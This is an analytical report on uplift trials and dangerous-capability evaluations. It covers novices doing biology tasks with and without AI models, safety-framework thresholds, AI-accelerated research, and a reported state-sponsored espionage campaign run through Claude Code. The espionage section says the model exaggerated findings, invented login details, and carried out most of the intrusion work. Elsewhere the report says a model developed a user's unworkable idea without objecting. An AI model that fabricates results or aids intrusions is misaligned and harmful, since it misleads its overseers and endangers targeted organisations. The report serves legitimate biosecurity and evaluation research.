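In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices tasks from eight benchmarks. Most of the team worked at Scale AI, a data company, or SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Ten people from fields such as English, film and psychology answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one longer coding task each, with or without models. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a single question to 13 hours for the longest task. Novices with models could switch between several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and could also search the web.

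After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models. The figure in the abstract's "4.16× more accurate" is an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, so novices with models got about three and a half times as many answers right as those with the internet alone. The odds ratio's 95% confidence interval is 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to an accuracy with models of 12% to 27% if accuracy without them is 5%.

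Novices with models did better than novices without them on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that come up in virology laboratories, their score rose from 0.051 to 0.277. The exception was a long virology task, where novices scored 0.534 with models and 0.582 without. Everyone who did that task received the key scientific paper, so a model couldn't help by finding it. This suggests that some of the improvement on the other benchmarks came from finding information. However, the evidence is weak because it comes from one task with about 15 participants, whose instructions accidentally left out part of the task.

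Assisted novices also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. The result shows that a novice with a model and plenty of time can match a hurried expert, but not that the novice has an expert's ability.

### Why the models often did better alone

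Zhang and colleagues also tested the models alone on the benchmarks, and the models often scored higher than the novices using models.

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.253 | 0.492 (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 0.422 | 0.605 (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.278 | 0.211 (best model), 0.107 (average model) |

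On the first benchmark in the table, novices using models scored 24 points lower than the best model alone, even though the conditions mostly favoured the novices. On most benchmarks, the models answered each question in one attempt, while the novices could spend more than an hour on it, compare several models and look things up.

The comparison favours the models in one respect, because researchers can pick the best model after seeing the scores, while novices have to choose without knowing which is best. The novices sent about a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the rest to a range of other models, some of them weaker. They might have done better by using the best model every time.

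The scoring may also exaggerate the loss. Questions on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test list several statements, and the person or model has to select every correct one. If a question has five statements that must all be judged correctly, and errors are independent, a score of 0.492 requires about 87% accuracy on each statement and a score of 0.253 requires about 76%. A moderate drop in accuracy on each statement can therefore halve the score.

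Many of the novices probably never saw the best model's answer, rather than seeing right answers and rejecting them. If they had always started from that model's answers and corrected none of its errors, they would have had to change about half of its right answers to wrong ones to fall from 0.492 to 0.253, which seems unlikely. ChatBench found something similar with general-knowledge questions, where people who ended up with a wrong answer had often asked a different question from the one on the test.

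The novices' notes suggest one way this could happen. Two participants complained that a model had looked for the single best answer when several could be correct. The prompt for the solo runs included an instruction to identify every correct statement. A novice who left out that instruction would get a worse answer from the same model, and might not realise why.

### The exception on Humanity's Last Exam

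Novices beat the best model most clearly on Humanity's Last Exam. This result is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on less structured, open-ended tasks, though the suggestion may be true.

The study used only 18 questions from the exam, and the novices' score of 0.278 is consistent with five right answers. The best model's score of 21% equals just under four. If the novices' true success rate had also been 21%, they would have got five or more questions right about a third of the time. Their lead over the average model is harder to explain by chance, because a true rate of 11%, the average model's score, would produce five or more right answers only about 4% of the time.

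The novices had up to four hours for each question and could use several models and the web. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models resubmit answers, with no person involved, added about 9 points on this exam. That gain is larger than the novices' 7-point lead, although the models and questions were different.

A few participants also found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They continued with LAB-Bench because participants could find very few of its questions, and they asked participants not to look at the answers. There were only five right answers in total, so one or two from the web would be enough to erase the lead over the best model.

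### Checking, deferring and correcting

According to the analysis of the novices' notes, 83% tried to verify what a model told them, and 52% were unsure which model to believe when comparing answers. About 81% asked a model directly for the answer to a question. These percentages fit a base of 77 rather than the 57 people in the study, so it is unclear what they count.

Comparing models is one of the few ways a novice can find an error without knowing the subject. One participant noticed that Claude and Gemini gave conflicting answers on a point in a virology question, and looked for other sources to settle it. This check fails when the models all make the same mistake, because their agreement reassures the novice that the wrong answer is right.

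Checking did not make the novices' confidence reliable. When novices with models said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models. Novices with models were somewhat better at judging their own answers, but they still could not tell when they were finished.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. The review formula predicts this when the model is much better than the person. But participants decided for themselves how much to defer, so those who deferred more may have had easier questions or clearer answers from the models.

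Access to models raised the estimated rate of "major error correction" by 37 percentage points, with a wide interval of 6 to 67 points. The label covers any serious flaw that participants found and fixed, including their own, and in many cases a model may have pointed it out, so the increase isn't good evidence that novices often corrected the models. In the unadjusted data, about 17% of novices with models and 10% of those without made such a correction at least once. Because so few did, correcting the models can't have been a large part of what most novices contributed.

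### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether models help novices carry out physical laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks.

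Participants attempted five tasks that used harmless materials but required many of the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals, safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no instructions for the tasks, so they had to work out the method and choose the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

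The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four of the 77 people with models did so, compared with five of the 76 without.

| Task | Internet alone | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
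| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the one in cell culture came close. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the five tasks in a single statistical model after seeing the results. They estimated that access to an AI model makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (a drop of about a quarter) to 2.62. The estimated probability of at least some benefit was 86%.

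People with models also got further before they stopped. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps in total and compared the share of each group that completed each step. The model group did better on 21 steps and worse on the last step of molecular cloning. The count of 21 overstates the evidence, because anyone who reached the fifth step of a task had completed the first four, so the same people count many times. A better summary is the estimated probability that models helped people get further, which ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks.

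### Errors that novices could not correct

In the cloning task, participants had to select pieces of DNA and other materials before they could begin. The models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models sent their first request sooner than those without, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

A trained biologist might have seen from the list that something was wrong. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not recognise an incorrect or incomplete answer or know what to ask next. The novice then finds out only when the experiment fails, and the failure doesn't show whether the cause was a wrong material, a wrong instruction or a clumsy movement. The analyst in the pipeline session could attribute the error to the agent's rule because the agent had done all the work on the script. The novice did the laboratory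 work by hand, which made the model's errors hard to tell apart from the novice's own.

Each new attempt also takes much longer in a laboratory than on a computer, where a novice who gets a wrong answer can ask again in seconds. In the cloning task, participants had to prepare a sample and then wait up to a day for sequencing results. They could make few such attempts in eight weeks, so a model's early error is harder to recover from in the laboratory than it would be on a computer.

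Some of what the novices needed may also be hard to put into words. Both groups most often named YouTube as helpful, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment or what healthy cells look like. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, so the models had to rely on those novices' descriptions of what was happening.

Between weeks two and eight, participants who had models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the first group probably lost confidence because of the models rather than the difficulty of the work.

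### Why more use did not predict success

Participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens over the study. Hong and colleagues tested whether heavier users did better, but only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of extra use, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. The corresponding figure for uploaded images was 0.95. Neither result was statistically significant.

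The interval for the effect of model use is wide enough to include a large benefit, so the data don't show that using a model more is useless. Even if each question helped a little, heavy users could end up with the same success rate as light users, because people who are stuck ask more questions. Researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random to find out whether more use helps.

Hong and colleagues suggest that participants may not have been skilled enough at prompting to use models effectively. That fits the study by Riedl and Weidmann, in which people differed in how well they worked with a model. A better question might prevent an error that 20 more ordinary questions would not reveal.

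People's own reasoning ability predicted success more clearly. Each additional standard deviation on a test of nonverbal reasoning was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success at cell culture. This relationship was similar with and without models, so the models did not noticeably reduce the advantage of people who reason well. But the trial was too small to detect a modest reduction, and participants took the reasoning test only at the end.

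### How large is the gap between screen and laboratory?

The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes from such results that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. This is probably right, but the headline figures exaggerate the contrast, because the 4.16 for computer-based tasks is an odds ratio and the 1.42 for laboratory work is a ratio of success rates. As a ratio of success rates, the computer-based result is about 3.5, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3. The laboratory interval reaches 2.62, so the two overlap slightly.

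Differences between the models are unlikely to explain the gap, since both studies mostly used models from the same months of 2025. But the studies had different participants and defined success differently. Answering a question correctly takes one good result, while completing the core sequence takes three, each with many steps that can fail.

The human contribution also differs between benchmark questions and laboratory work. A model can answer a benchmark question by itself, so a novice who asks badly or overrules it may only make the result worse. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored lower than the best model alone, even though novices generally did better with models than without. A chatbot cannot do the physical work of a laboratory task, so its solo score is zero and every success depends on a person. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the gain over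 the model alone was therefore 5.2 points, even though uplift was −1.4 points.

However, the novices' lack of manual skill was only part of the problem, and the models had shortcomings too. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet over half of the novices managed it without a model. It was also the task on which models appeared to help most. The models failed most obviously in cloning, where they had to analyse sequences, which is computer work. A model that did this reliably might help novices considerably, even if it could not teach them manual skills.

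The physical limit may also change, because a robot can take over some of the handling. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents one of the eight benchmarks in the computer-based study, describes a test in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot that assembled DNA. Someone still has to set up and supply the robot.

### What newer models change

The models in both studies are now well over a year old, and four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was under way. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), proposes running such trials about twice a year and explains that their outcome depends both on what the model can do at its best and on how skilfully people use it. The results could therefore change if models improve, people get better at using them, or someone builds a more convenient tool around the same model.

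Models working alone have improved. *ABC-Bench* reports that leading models match or exceed experts on its tasks. *LABBench2* (2026) introduces a harder successor to LAB-Bench, partly because models were close to the maximum score on some sections of the original. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic's April 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 0.574 against 0.221 for experts, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the company's own results. The assisted novices of 2025 scored 0.277 on their selection of questions. Novices with the newer model would probably score higher, but because the model is right more often, they would also have more chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

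Trials with people are slower to appear. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic. That trial had 8 to 10 people per group. A more recent trial, reported in Mythos Preview's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), is useful because it also tested the model alone.

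In that trial, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training to write a complete protocol for a difficult, previously published virology procedure. They had 16 hours and did no laboratory work. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number of protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
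| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone, as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six who had only the internet, so the model helped them. But they did no better on average than the model did alone, so even people with years of training seem to have added little to the model's written protocols. The groups are small, and a difference of 0.3 failures between the averages means nothing by itself. The best protocol by a biologist with the model had two critical failures, while the model's own attempts had three to five. One biologist may have corrected errors the model would have left in, or the difference may be due to the number of attempts, since the best of 12 will usually beat the best of five.

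Every protocol had at least one critical failure, and even with a perfect one, the novices would still have had to do the laboratory work. The trial therefore doesn't show how novices would perform at the bench with a 2026 model. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and biology experts to predict that performance. Before the results of Active Site's trial came out, their median forecast was that 27% of novices with models would complete the core tasks. The actual figure was 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%. After learning the result, the group expected 7% to complete the tasks in a repeat with 2026 models. They may have overcorrected for their first forecast, given how quickly models have improved since the trial.

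Anthropic's system card also describes tests in which more than a dozen specialists questioned Mythos Preview about their own and neighbouring fields. Several independently concluded that it helps most in the fields a user knows least about. One warned that it may seem so partly because people find it hard to recognise errors outside their own field. In a separate trial with ten biologists, graders found that the model had sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea in detail without questioning it. A novice is more likely to start with such an idea and less likely to notice that the model should have objected.

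## What do dangerous-capability evaluations miss when they assume either autonomy or assistance?

Dangerous-capability evaluations can miss the risk from a skilled person who hands most of the work to a model and steps in only where it fails. Neither of the two usual tests covers this case. In one, an agent attempts a harmful task, or a safe substitute for it, with no human help. The other is an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people, usually novices. A model can therefore score low on both tests and still make some people much more dangerous.

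### Which thresholds assume which kind of use

AI companies word the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of concern, High and Critical. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". Anthropic added several thresholds to its policy in March 2025 and has since changed some of them.

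| Framework | Area | Wording | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Help for a novice |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical | Attacks on well-defended systems "without human intervention", or from only a high-level goal | Autonomy |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement, High | Like giving every researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant" | Help for an expert |
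| Google DeepMind | Biological and similar weapons | Uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" | Help for a particular group |
| Google DeepMind | AI research, automation | "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" | Autonomy |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Biological and similar weapons | Uplift to "moderately resourced state programs" | Help for a government |
| Anthropic, 2025 | AI research | "fully automate entry-level AI research work" | Autonomy |

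A trial with novices can test the first of these thresholds but provides little evidence about a state weapons programme, whose staff could correct model mistakes that novices would miss.

Some thresholds for AI research depend on the overall result, however people and models divide the work. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, includes one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than more computing power or other inputs. This threshold covers partial automation, but the company can't check it by running a model on a set of tasks.

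Google DeepMind has an acceleration level as well as an automation level. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached.

### "The model fails alone, so the risk is low"

This inference has two premises:

1. The model rarely or never completes the dangerous task alone.
2. Nobody who wants to do harm can supply what the model lacks.

An autonomy test measures only whether a model can finish a task alone. Suppose one model always fails only the seventh step of a ten-step task, while another always fails eight of the steps. Both score zero, but a person who can do the seventh step will succeed every time with the first model. Even when errors fall on different steps each time, a few corrections can greatly raise the chance of finishing a long task, as in the 20-step example.

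Correcting a task can be easier than doing it, so it is only partly true that the people who can make those corrections are scarce and need the model least. A person may be able to see that a program has failed without being able to write one that works. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions, users with an intermediate grasp of the subject succeeded almost as often as experts. The people who gain most may therefore be those who can recognise a failure but could not do the whole task themselves.

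An agent may save experts time even if it doesn't raise their success rate. Suppose a specialist succeeds in 60% of attempts with or without an agent, but an attempt takes 100 hours by hand and 10 with the agent. An uplift trial that scores only whether each person succeeds in a single attempt will show no benefit. But in 1,000 hours, the specialist could expect 6 successes without the agent and 60 with it. The time saved matters less when something else limits the number of attempts, such as rare materials or the chance of getting caught after a few attempts.

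Another reply is that autonomous tests are often generous. Evaluators may give the agent good tools, many attempts and no one trying to stop it, so a failure is more reassuring than the score alone suggests. But extra attempts and automatic checks can't provide a fact that the agent has no way to find, or a judgment about which of several goals is worth pursuing.

Evaluators sometimes can't establish the first premise either. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, its tasks were not hard enough to set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgment also relied on other evidence, including some from Anthropic.

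### "Novices gained little, so the risk is low"

Here the argument starts from an uplift trial and needs three premises:

1. Novices with the model did little better than novices without it.
2. The people who might do harm would get no more out of the model than those novices did.
3. Newer models will not change the result.

More skilled users are one exception to the second premise. Another is that users may get less from a model than it can achieve alone, as novices did on the molecular biology questions. If a novice's vague questions or unnecessary changes are making the result worse, a better interface could improve it without teaching the novice any biology. One capable person could build that interface and share it with many others.

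The third premise can fail suddenly if a single step causes most of the failures. In this invented example, novices must complete four steps, and success at each is independent of the others.

| | Steps 1, 2 and 4 | Step 3 | All four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 80% each | 10% | 5% |
| With an older model | 90% each | 10% | 7% |
| With a newer model | 90% each | 80% | 58% |

The older model helps with three of the four steps, but a trial that counts only complete successes shows an uplift of two percentage points. With 75 people in each group, that is one or two people, too few to distinguish from chance. The newer model improves on the older one only at step 3, yet the uplift rises to 53 percentage points.

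In biology, the low result on step 3 could hold for several generations of models if the step requires manual skill and weeks of growing cells, because better written advice may do little to help. But if the step requires choosing the right genetic sequence on a computer, the next model might do it reliably. The laboratory trial found both kinds of difficulty, so its result is reassuring mainly about the steps that people had to do by hand. Hacking and AI research have far fewer physical steps, so there is less reason to expect a low result in those fields to last.

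### An espionage campaign with a few human decisions

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign, to choose the targets and approve the moves between major stages.

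The model sometimes exaggerated what it had found, invented login details or presented public information as secret. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An autonomous test might have counted each of these errors as a failure, but for the group they meant extra work, because its operators could check the results and carry on. An uplift trial with novices would have been no better a guide to what the group could do, since novices would have lacked its experience and the software it had built to direct the model.

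If the 80% to 90% referred to the time that people would otherwise have spent, the same staff could have run five to ten times as many operations. Anthropic's report doesn't support an estimate that precise, because it has no comparison with what the group would have achieved without AI, and a share of the work is not the same as a share of the hours. It also doesn't show what would have happened if the operators had approved everything automatically. They may have stepped in at some decision points out of caution rather than because the model needed help. The case is strong evidence that skilled attackers found this way of working useful, but weak evidence about how much it added.

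A controlled trial can measure what a model adds to a person's abilities, but an old trial may mislead. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes a trial with 62 of its employees, half of them experienced in hacking and half not. Each attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the largest Llama 3 model as well. Neither group did significantly better with the model. If anything, the design favoured the model, because everyone had already had some practice before using it. But the model was a 2024 chatbot, so the result is very weak evidence about agents that can run programs themselves, like the one the espionage group was using by the next year.

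Cybersecurity also shows how a company can treat an inconclusive test. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out having reached the Critical level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. This puts the burden of proof on showing that the capability is absent. By contrast, Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report leaves cyber risks out of its core threat models, apparently because the company did not consider them catastrophic enough on their own. He argues that Anthropic needs to deal with them anyway.

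### AI research that people still steer

People worry that using models for AI research will speed up the development of better models until there is too little time to test each one and build safeguards. A company could reach that point while its researchers still choose every project.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) found that the argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR also thought the survey provided little evidence, because it had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

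By summer, the distinction between automation and acceleration mattered more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an updated threshold for AI research and covers models including Mythos 5, which METR had judged probably unable to automate long projects alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

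The two judgements about Mythos 5 are compatible. Suppose a researcher spends 100 hours on a project, 90 of them writing code, running experiments and reading results, and 10 choosing what to try and deciding what the results mean. If agents take over the 90 hours, the researcher can steer ten projects in the time that one used to take, or five if checking the agents' work adds another 10 hours per project. The agents might never finish a project without that steering, so their solo score could still be zero.

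METR studied Anthropic's research unusually closely, spending eleven weeks with its internal data and holding about 15 interviews with its staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

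The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

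*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that progress at Anthropic was relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. But the evidence goes beyond the index. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders have to trust METR's judgement more than they would in an ordinary study.

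The benchmarks in the index test models alone, but how fast scores rise depends on researchers, models and computers together. Isolating AI's contribution would require knowing how fast Anthropic would have progressed without it, and no such comparison exists. METR roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that would mean AI added 0.8 times the original pace, while hiring and other changes added the remaining 0.2. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the answer.

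Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers' work. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power for training. If each had contributed one unit a year and computing's contribution stayed the same, doubling the total would require three units from methods. If methods had contributed two units and computing one, methods would need to contribute five, or 2.5 times as much.

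Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which

progress in methods = √(researchers' labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling progress in methods requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Cotra uses this range to allow for uncertainty, then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

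That is close to the average of 12 that Anthropic staff gave when asked how much AI sped up their own work, but the agreement is weak support. The staff voted with emoji in informal polls, and programmers in METR's first trial had misjudged even whether AI was helping them. New tasks may also inflate the average. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people now try many experiments they used to skip because each took a day or two to set up. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on labour and computing power being equally important. If experiments matter more, even a tenfold increase in labour would not double the pace.

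Computing power may be AI research's closest equivalent to the physical limit in biology, because a researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for machines to run them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR's conclusions as showing no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz also points out that outsiders who saw only released models could reasonably have concluded that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The case for a lasting increase in that rate became much stronger when METR added models that Anthropic had used internally but not released.

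In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that Anthropic does not think that model has met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

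### What a low score can rule out

The risk from a model depends on the best way of using it that is open to each person who might do harm. That may mean leaving it to work alone, asking it for advice, or letting it do most of the work and correcting it now and then. For a given person,

increase in success = best chance with the model − chance without the model

The best chance with the model is the highest of the person's chance alone, the model's chance alone and their chance together. Here are three invented people attempting the same computer-based task:

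| | Person alone | Model alone | Together | Best option | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 5% | 3% | Leave it to the model | 4 points |
| Person with some training | 10% | 5% | 45% | Work together | 35 points |
| Specialist | 70% | 5% | 72% | Work together | 2 points |

An autonomous test would yield 5%, and a trial with novices would show an uplift of two points. Both results would be accurate, but both would miss the person who gains 35 points, as would a trial with only specialists.

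The highest figure in each row is an upper limit, since people don't always know which option is best. For example, the novice in the table would do better to leave the model alone, but might keep interfering. How often each kind of person tries also matters. With the table's figures, the model adds as many expected successes for one specialist who makes ten attempts as for five novices who each try once and leave the work to it.

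Until evaluators vary the amount of human help directly, they can learn more from a low autonomous score by looking at where the model failed. Failures spread across many steps, each needing a different rare skill, are good evidence that risk is low for now. If most attempts failed at one step that a competent programmer could fix in a few minutes, the score is evidence of low risk only from people who don't have such a programmer. If the model ran out of time, the score may not be evidence of low risk even from those people.

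To interpret a low uplift score, evaluators need to know how well the model performs alone. If the model alone did no better than the novices using it, its own ability probably helped keep the score low. If it did much better, the novices may have limited its performance, and a change of interface could raise the risk without any change to the model. The model alone scores zero on a laboratory task, so evaluators have to make the comparison separately for the steps done on a computer.

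## How could an evaluation measure success at different levels of human help?

An evaluation could measure the effect of human help directly by giving the same tasks to a model alone, to the model with different kinds of help, and to experts working without the model. The model-only runs are cheap enough to repeat before every release. Trials with people cost far more, and a long one may finish after the next model has come out.

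### Six arms on the same tasks

An arm of an experiment is a group that works under one set of conditions. Every arm in this design gets the same written brief with all the facts the task requires, so a person can't raise the score just by supplying missing context. The scores are invented.

| Arm | Human input | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Model, one attempt | None | 20% |
| Model, equal resources | None, but the same time, tools and retries as the arms with people | 35% |
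| Model, prompted to continue | Messages such as "please continue" | 40% |
| Model with a novice | Whatever the novice chooses | 45% |
| Model with an expert | Whatever the expert chooses | 80% |
| Expert alone | All of the work | 50% |

The model has to submit one final answer in every arm, so that it gets no credit for correct answers it did not choose. The evaluator should send the prompts to continue at fixed times, so that their timing doesn't reveal mistakes.

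| Comparison | Difference | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal resources minus one attempt | 15 points | Extra time, tools and retries |
| Prompted to continue minus equal resources | 5 points | Getting the model to keep working |
| With a novice minus prompted to continue | 5 points | What a novice adds beyond that |
| With an expert minus with a novice | 35 points | Expertise |
| With an expert minus expert alone | 30 points | Uplift for experts |

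Comparing the expert's sessions only with a single attempt by the model would credit the expert with 60 points, but 20 of those points come from more resources and from prompts that a timer could send.

Testers can check whether a second model would make some of the same corrections as the expert by adding an arm in which that model reviews the work, within the same total computing budget. If that arm scored 55%, the second model's review would have accounted for 15 of the 40 points that the expert adds beyond prompts to continue. This matters for dangerous tasks because a second model is much easier to get than an expert.

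Measuring how much the model helps novices requires a seventh arm, in which novices work without it. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, used a design close to this one, with 573 consultants and data-science tasks that ChatGPT could not solve alone. Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it but lower than expert data scientists.

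An evaluation may also benefit from an arm between novice and expert. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

### Success against minutes of human work

These arms vary who helps, but not how long they spend helping. Evaluators could vary that too, and plot the share of tasks solved against the minutes of human work allowed per task. In this invented example, an expert helps two models:

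| Expert's minutes per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 10% |
| 5 | 70% | 25% |
| 15 | 76% | 50% |
| 30 | 79% | 70% |
| 60 | 80% | 80% |

The two models solve the same number of tasks if the expert has an hour for each task, but without help, model A solves six times as many as model B. The curve also shows how much human time each model needs to reach a given success rate. To solve 70% of tasks, model A needs five minutes of help per task and model B needs 30. At that success rate, ten hours of an expert's time would produce 84 successes with model A and 14 with model B.

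The closest real example is METR's pilot, which compared two models by the active human hours needed to reach the same result. Adding runs with no human time would give the starting point of each curve.

Testers should set time limits at random rather than let people choose when to stop. People finish easy tasks quickly and spend longer on hard ones, so if they choose their own times, more human work could appear to cause failure. A method that takes less human time is to save the work at several points in an hour-long session and let the model finish alone from each saved copy, as in the replay experiments described earlier. However, this may underestimate what a few minutes of help can do, because someone with an hour might spend the first five minutes reading, while someone with only five minutes would give the most important instruction at once.

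A written hint is even less help, and testers can give the same one to every model. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, asked agents to choose the next experiment at 20 points in real laboratory records. The best two agents met about 41% of the grading criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they were not using. However, a hint is a lot of help if its writer knows what the laboratory decided.

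The evaluation should also record what people did with their time. Suppose the expert's hour in the example divides like this:

| Minutes spent on | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and checking | 45 | 15 |
| Explaining or making repairs | 5 | 35 |
| Choosing the next step | 10 | 10 |

With model A, the expert mostly looks for errors, which are rare, so a good automatic test could save much of the hour. With model B, the expert spends more than half the hour on repairs, which need someone who knows the subject. The people who code the sessions should not know which model was used, and two of them should code the same sessions to check that they agree.

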